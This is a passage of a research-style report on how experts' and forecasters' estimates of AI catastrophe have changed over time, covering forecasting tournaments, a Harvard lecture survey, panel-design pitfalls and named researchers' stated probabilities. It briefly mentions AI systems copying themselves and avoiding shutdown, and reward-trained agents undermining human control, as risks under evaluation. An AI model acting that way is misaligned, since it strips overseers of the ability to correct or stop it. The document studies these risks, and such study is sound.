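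Asking about slow and rapid progress separately will help researchers interpret any later change in the estimates. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. Ignoring the cases in between, the overall estimate is 4%. If the expert later raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the overall estimate rises to 6%, even though they think each kind of progress is as dangerous as before. By putting all three questions to the same people again, researchers can tell whether an estimate changed because the expert expects a different pace of progress or because they changed their mind about the danger.

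The Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the catastrophe questions by September 2026. The panel's next wave, in June and July, covered AI's benefits, such as longer lives and faster economic growth. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists no repeat of the catastrophe questions, and the institute was still quoting the earlier figures in September. Because the panel has estimated catastrophic risk only once, there is no evidence yet of whether its members are becoming more or less worried.

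In the same month the institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which will update far more often. It shows the median forecast of the four models that score highest on a capabilities index, with at most one model from each family. At launch, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Here too, the median can move when new models replace old ones, even if no model would have changed its forecast.

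### Debates between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Other projects have asked people for their estimates before and after they heard from those who disagreed. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other fields (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

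*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study in which superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate online groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. In principle, this order separates the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of talking to opponents.

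The two sides converged little at either stage. The specialists were more pessimistic than the other side, most of all about long-run threats from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers paid participants to share their best arguments, yet after four months neither side had materially moved the other. The organisers called this the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament.

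In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single topic. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

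| Group | Median chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. In relative terms, the concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end.

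Persuasion may explain little of even this small convergence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. With 11 people in a group, one or two can move the median. The project also had no comparison group of similar people who forecast twice, eight weeks apart, without debating in between.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant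 expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates for a wider range of bad outcomes were 40% and 30%.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether an evaluation group like METR would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants forecast that learning the answer to one of these leading questions would shrink the gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 points out of 22.7. They did not expect the next several years of evidence to bring them close to agreement. If the institute questions them again in 2030, it can check whether their views changed as little as they predicted.

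For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their views on AI risk. If people do respond to their peers' views, a change in a field's membership can lead existing members to change their minds. Suppose worried newcomers raise a field's average estimate from 20% to 27% while existing members' estimates stay the same. Existing members who read the new average as a sign that their colleagues have become more worried may then raise their own estimates. A panel would record real changes in individuals' views, even though turnover originally caused them.

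The two projects are the best evidence that argument alone does little to change the views of people who have already thought about the question. Exposure to arguments is therefore less likely to have caused the large differences between surveys of safety researchers taken only months apart. But the institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views may be harder to persuade than the average researcher. The sceptics also said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them more than theory, so they might change their minds faster in response to events than to debate.

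### An evening at Harvard

A public lecture in March 2026 produced larger changes in about an hour. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. Of about 180 attendees, 129 completed an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 completed one afterward. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people.

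The median estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the figures are midpoints of the seven ranges respondents chose from, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The median could therefore only stay the same or move by a whole range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

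The least familiar people moved most. One person who had heard nothing about the arguments before is not in the table.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

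None of the ten self-described experts moved up, but ten people are too few to show that experts react differently. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. The fact that two moved down is even weaker evidence. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts might have been more ready to engage with the counterarguments, but describe the result as tentative.

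The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 did not answer afterwards, and those who answered both times may have liked the talk more than those who didn't. Some of them may also have felt that a higher number was expected. People rated their own familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have influenced those ratings too. Soares, who gave the talk, is an author of both the book and the study.

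A gap of one hour also can't show whether the changes lasted, and nobody has reported a later survey of the Harvard audience. In the 2016 experiment with essays on AI risk, about a third of the added concern had gone after a month. A trend over several years depends on an argument's lasting effect, and a study this short measures only the immediate one.

The result still matters for turnover. The familiarity groups had similar estimates before the talk, but the less familiar ones had higher estimates after it. If people join AI safety soon after hearing a persuasive case, a survey might find newcomers more worried than veterans even though both started with similar estimates. Some of that extra worry could fade within a year or two, and in a repeated survey that grouped people by year of entry, it would look as if they had been reassured.

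### What can go wrong with a panel

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes in their views from noise. This works only if the people who keep answering resemble those who stop, and if taking part doesn't alter their views.

Dropout is the more obvious danger. Like departures from the field, it hides changes of mind, because participants who have become less worried may lose interest and ignore the next invitation. If their first estimates were the same as everyone else's, comparing the first answers of those who dropped out and those who stayed would not reveal the problem.

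Zhang and colleagues could compare the 2016 respondents who replied in 2019 with those who didn't only by background. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI earlier in both surveys, which may be one reason the matched group's first forecast was four years later than the full sample's. The difference in background would bias the measured change in forecasts only if researchers educated in Asia changed their minds differently from the rest. No one can tell whether they did, because 86% of the original respondents have no usable second answer.

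LEAP has kept more of its members, though over a much shorter period. Nine months after its first wave, 264 people answered again. That is about four-fifths of the first wave if it was about as large as the second, which had 335 experts and superforecasters. People who stay with a demanding project may also differ in temperament from those who leave. One participant in the 2022 tournament found it a drag at times, but continued out of commitment, interest in forecasting and the prospect of payment. In the 2023 project, the sceptics put in more hours than the concerned group and met more deadlines. If sceptics were also more reliable in a long-running panel, its later waves would include a larger share of them.

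Answering a question once can also change how people answer it the second time. People who have written down a number may remember it and repeat it to appear consistent, which hides real change. The question may also prompt them to read about the subject, which can change their views in ways that their colleagues' views don't change. After a year, members of a monthly panel who explain their forecasts in writing will have thought about AI more systematically than most people in their profession. Memory is a smaller problem when the two answers are three years apart, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, than when they are an hour apart, as at Harvard.

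Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts for ratings in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons, see what others wrote, and can then revise their ratings. A shift between rounds would mainly reflect the influence of other participants, so it would be little evidence of how opinion was changing outside the study.

A third fault, regression to the mean, affects any analysis that sorts panel members by their first answer. Credences vary from day to day, so people who give very high numbers once will on average give lower ones the next time. Suppose a group's mean is 20% both times, and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8. People who first said 60% will then average about 52% the second time, and those who first said 5% will average about 8%. A researcher who looked only at these subgroups might report that pessimists had become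 less worried and optimists more worried, even though nobody's underlying view had changed.

Both groups in the 2023 collaboration moved this way, each slightly towards the other. Regression may explain this, depending on how the institute chose participants. If it used the same forecasts to select them and to measure their starting point, some convergence was likely even without discussion. If participants gave a new forecast after selection, most of the regression had happened before the project began. Regression doesn't explain the pattern at Harvard, because Kestin and Soares sorted people by familiarity and the groups' first answers were similar.

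Even a panel without these faults leaves out everyone who joined the field after it began. A panel of all 400 people working on AI safety in 2022, with no dropouts, would have covered only about 36% of the field in 2025.

Organisers can deal with several faults by adding a fresh sample in each wave. The newcomers in that sample show what entrants believe. If its long-standing members give the same answers as panel members with similar experience, dropout and repeated questioning have probably done little to distort the panel's results. Zhang and colleagues had both a panel and a fresh sample in 2019, but they couldn't make this check on their main forecast because the wording differed between the two.

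### Community surveys and safety researchers

The effective altruism community has answered regular surveys for about a decade. Rethink Priorities has matched some respondents across surveys by email address, but mainly to estimate how many people stay in the movement. The 2019 survey relied on respondents' memories to find out whether they had switched causes.

People's memories of their past views are less reliable than answers they gave at the time. Those who now take AI risk seriously may wrongly remember always having done so, or may exaggerate their earlier scepticism because it makes a better story. Comparing each person's answers across surveys would avoid this problem, but the surveys ask how much priority each cause deserves, not how likely a catastrophe is.

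None of these panels follows AI safety researchers as a group. LEAP's think-tank and industry members probably include some, but its published categories don't separate them. The 2023 collaboration had 11 concerned specialists, whom the organisers picked for their views. The 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers were anonymous. So the only evidence of how individual safety researchers changed their minds is what they remember and what they have said in public.

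Survey organisers can match a person's answers from different rounds without knowing who the person is. To allow this, respondents can make up a code from facts that only they would combine, such as the first letters of a parent's name and a childhood street, and enter it each time.

Such a panel could be small. If answers vary as much as they did at the 2026 summit, and the correlation between a person's first and second answers is 0.8, then 12 people who answer twice measure the average change as precisely as two separate samples of 59 people each. Twelve volunteers might still be unrepresentative, so an organiser would do better to recruit 50 or 60 researchers from a range of employers.

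## What named researchers have said at different dates

Few researchers have publicly answered the same question about AI catastrophe twice. The table gives estimates from three who have answered similar questions at different dates: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Christiano is the alignment researcher mentioned earlier who warned in 2023 that his estimates varied from day to day.

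| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Before late 2024 | Human extinction from AI | 10% | – |
| | 2024 | "The existential threat", as a personal view | More than 50% | – |
| | Late 2024 | Human extinction from AI within 30 years | 10% to 20% | View had "not really" changed |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | 22% | – |
| | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | Fast progress, alignment still difficult |
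| | September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% | The same |
| | November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Hundreds of new mathematical results by AI |
| Hendrycks | 2021, recalled in 2023 | "p(doom)", not defined | About 20% | – |
| | 2023 | The same | Over 80% | – |

Hinton's estimates show no clear trend. NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity* describes his change from 10% to 10–20% as an increase. But when a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether his view had changed, he replied, "Not really".

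Hinton's personal estimate of more than 50% comes from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This figure may be his view before he allows for colleagues who disagree, and the lower range may be his view afterwards. The website presents the danger as extreme and lists only the higher figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives only the lower range. Someone who took one figure from each source could report a large fall in Hinton's estimate, although he gave both in the same year.

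Hendrycks reported the largest change, a fourfold rise in his estimate over two years. However, he gave the earlier figure from memory, and nobody can check whether he meant the same thing by "doom" at both dates.

### Researchers without two comparable figures

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, seems to have become less worried. In July 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. Manifold's *P(Doom)*, a page for betting on his next estimate, quotes his reasoning. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, a chance above 50% that AI or people would then use it against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. Multiplying the three gives at least 12.5%, and the second figure would have to be 80% to reach 20%.

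In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. He gave no number, so his estimate could have fallen to 15% or to 2%. New answers to the same three questions would be more informative than a new overall estimate, because they could show, for example, that he expected powerful AI sooner but thought it less likely to turn on people.

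In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of doom at 70%. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a chance above 50% that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. The later figure is a forecast of how fast AI will improve, not of whether the result will be a catastrophe.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, wrote in 2026 that an AI takeover in the next ten years was about 35% likely. In 2021, one reader's database listed an estimate from him that was higher than that year's survey results. If that estimate had no ten-year limit, he could have become more worried even if his 2026 number was lower. The only available statement about Yudkowsky's confidence is a correction on the book's website that it is not as high as 99.999%.

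### Christiano's estimates

Christiano's one-year estimates from September and November 2026 are the best-matched pair in the table. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI might soon automate AI research and so improve very quickly, and that recent incidents suggested AI agents trained to maximise reward could come to undermine human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November Christiano also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

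Christiano's wording is consistent with a much smaller rise than the apparent one from 4% to 10% in ten weeks. In relative terms, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, because 10 is two and a half times 4 while 4 is four times 1. He also described the September numbers as subjective and not precise or stable.

The later starting date explains almost none of the difference. In September he assigned 4 points of risk to the first year and 11 to the next two years. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, starting the year ten weeks later raises the estimate by about 0.3 points.

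In a lecture on 10 November, Christiano said that the field's trajectory had been "extremely alarming" over the last three to six months (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Much of that period came before his September statement, so the trajectory helps explain why he was more worried than in earlier years, but not why he would be more worried than in September.

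Christiano also answered several other questions that month, and his answers ranged from 10% to about 50%.

| Question in November 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Misaligned AI prevents people from living normally within a year | About 20% |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| AI takeover within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

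The 20% figure comes from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. It includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it should be higher than the figure for takeover. The other two figures, from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), depend on how AI companies behave.

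Christiano's 22% from 2023 cannot be compared directly with his near 50% from November or his 15% from September, because the questions differed. The November figure therefore does not show that his estimate had more than doubled. The 22% covered takeover at any time, so 15% within three years probably means he had become more worried.

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. In his 2026 lecture he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of a takeover. The conditions aren't identical, and a three-year deadline would make the newer estimate more pessimistic, but the two are similar enough to suggest that he now expects dangerous AI much sooner, without necessarily thinking it will be much more dangerous when it arrives.

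Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe. The belief in gradual progress fits this interpretation, but the belief in safety is harder to reconcile with the 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future that he gave in 2023.

Joining the OpenAI board may also have affected what Christiano said. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one reader thought he had softened his writing. Another found the statement stark by his earlier standards, but accepted that being a director might have made it milder. He was on the board in both September and November, so this matters more for comparisons with 2023 than for comparisons between those two months.

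### Growing pessimism at MIRI

Rob Bensinger, the MIRI researcher who ran the May 2021 survey, wrote in 2023 that MIRI had become even more pessimistic and thought things were going terribly, "both at MIRI and in the alignment field at large". He said MIRI had opened up about this between 2020 and 2023.

The last phrase could mean that researchers throughout the field had become more pessimistic, or that MIRI's staff thought the field's work was going badly. It is evidence about other researchers' estimates only if it has the first meaning.

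The dates are when MIRI spoke openly, so some of the change in belief may have come earlier. Bensinger also thought MIRI was more likely to have understated its past worry than to have overstated it. If MIRI did understate it, its public statements would make the rise in its concern look larger than it was.

Bensinger knew these colleagues, so he is a credible witness to the direction of the change at MIRI. But an institute can also become more pessimistic when its optimists leave, and he gave no figures to show how far anyone's view moved. The five MIRI respondents in his 2021 survey averaged 80% on the question about intentions, so their average could have risen by at most 20 points. His account does show that MIRI had become more willing to speak openly, which a second set of figures would not.

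### The dispute over public estimates

Bensinger argued before the 2021 survey that public estimates of AI risk were too low. He was responding to Carlsmith's (2021) *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

Bensinger suspected that some effective altruists privately put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or 70% but looked for ways to justify 1% to 10%, because a higher number would make them look like cranks. He pointed to the range of 1% to 10% that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published in 2017. He also criticised a 2016 article by Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, for giving only a lower bound, "at least 10%", on the chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

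Carlsmith replied that 5% really was his best guess, although it moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He agreed that people might understate the risk to avoid sounding alarmist, but warned that they might also overstate it out of caution. Bensinger's account of opinion among safety researchers outside MIRI didn't match what Carlsmith had heard from specialists he consulted.

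Other commenters suspected bias in both directions, since low estimates protect a person's reputation and safety researchers are a self-selected group. One added that self-selection need not make the field's average too high, because the people who join early may be quicker to notice warning signs and so more accurate than everyone else.

The survey that followed seemed to support Bensinger, because its anonymous answers were higher than most public estimates. But one reader pointed out that three earlier surveys, in 2008, 2016 and August 2020, had produced lower numbers even though they were also anonymous. The 2020 survey is the strongest evidence against Bensinger's explanation, since it covered several of the same organisations.

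Some people give lower numbers in conversation than they believe. One commenter noticed that they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual of powerful AI arriving within ten years when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. Bensinger suggested that others might stay silent for fear of causing a panic or speeding up a race to build AI. He also thought that the first few people to publish estimates might have been optimists by chance, which would make it easier for other optimists to follow.

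If researchers become less reluctant to state high estimates, their public statements can show a false trend. A researcher who always believed the chance of catastrophe was 40%, but said 10% in 2021 and 40% in 2026, would seem to have become much more worried.

Stating a number can still draw criticism. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported a colleague who had resigned with a warning about extinction. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". According to Axios, many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or a form of marketing. Hubinger's figure, like Karnofsky's, is only a lower bound, so it would remain true if the estimate behind it rose from 15% to 60%.

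### Whose changes become public

Many researchers avoid giving a number, or give one too vague to show whether their view later changed. Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, said in 2023 that his estimate was probably between 10% and 90%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures because they don't distinguish people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from those who think it can but won't.

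People also have more reason to write about an estimate that has changed than about one that hasn't. One forum user who had published an estimate of 3.38% wrote an article a year later to explain a rise to 17.42%. Hinton's "not really" is on record because an interviewer asked him directly. Interviewing the same people regularly would therefore give a less biased record than waiting for them to announce a change.

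Individual researchers have publicly changed their estimates in both directions, and some have explained why. Christiano cited rapid progress and worrying incidents, and Bengio cited his own research. Both were responding to new developments, which fits the finding that months of debate barely changed experienced forecasters' estimates. Reasons given in public may be incomplete, though, especially when someone has just joined a company's board or is describing their own research.

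The record can't show how much the average researcher has changed, because those who change their estimates may be more likely to publish a second one. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers raise their estimates by 20 percentage points and the other 80 don't change theirs, so the average rise is 4 points. If half of those who changed publish a second estimate but only 5% of the others do, the 14 published pairs will show an average rise of about 14 points. Correcting for this would require knowing how many researchers kept the same estimate and never mentioned it.
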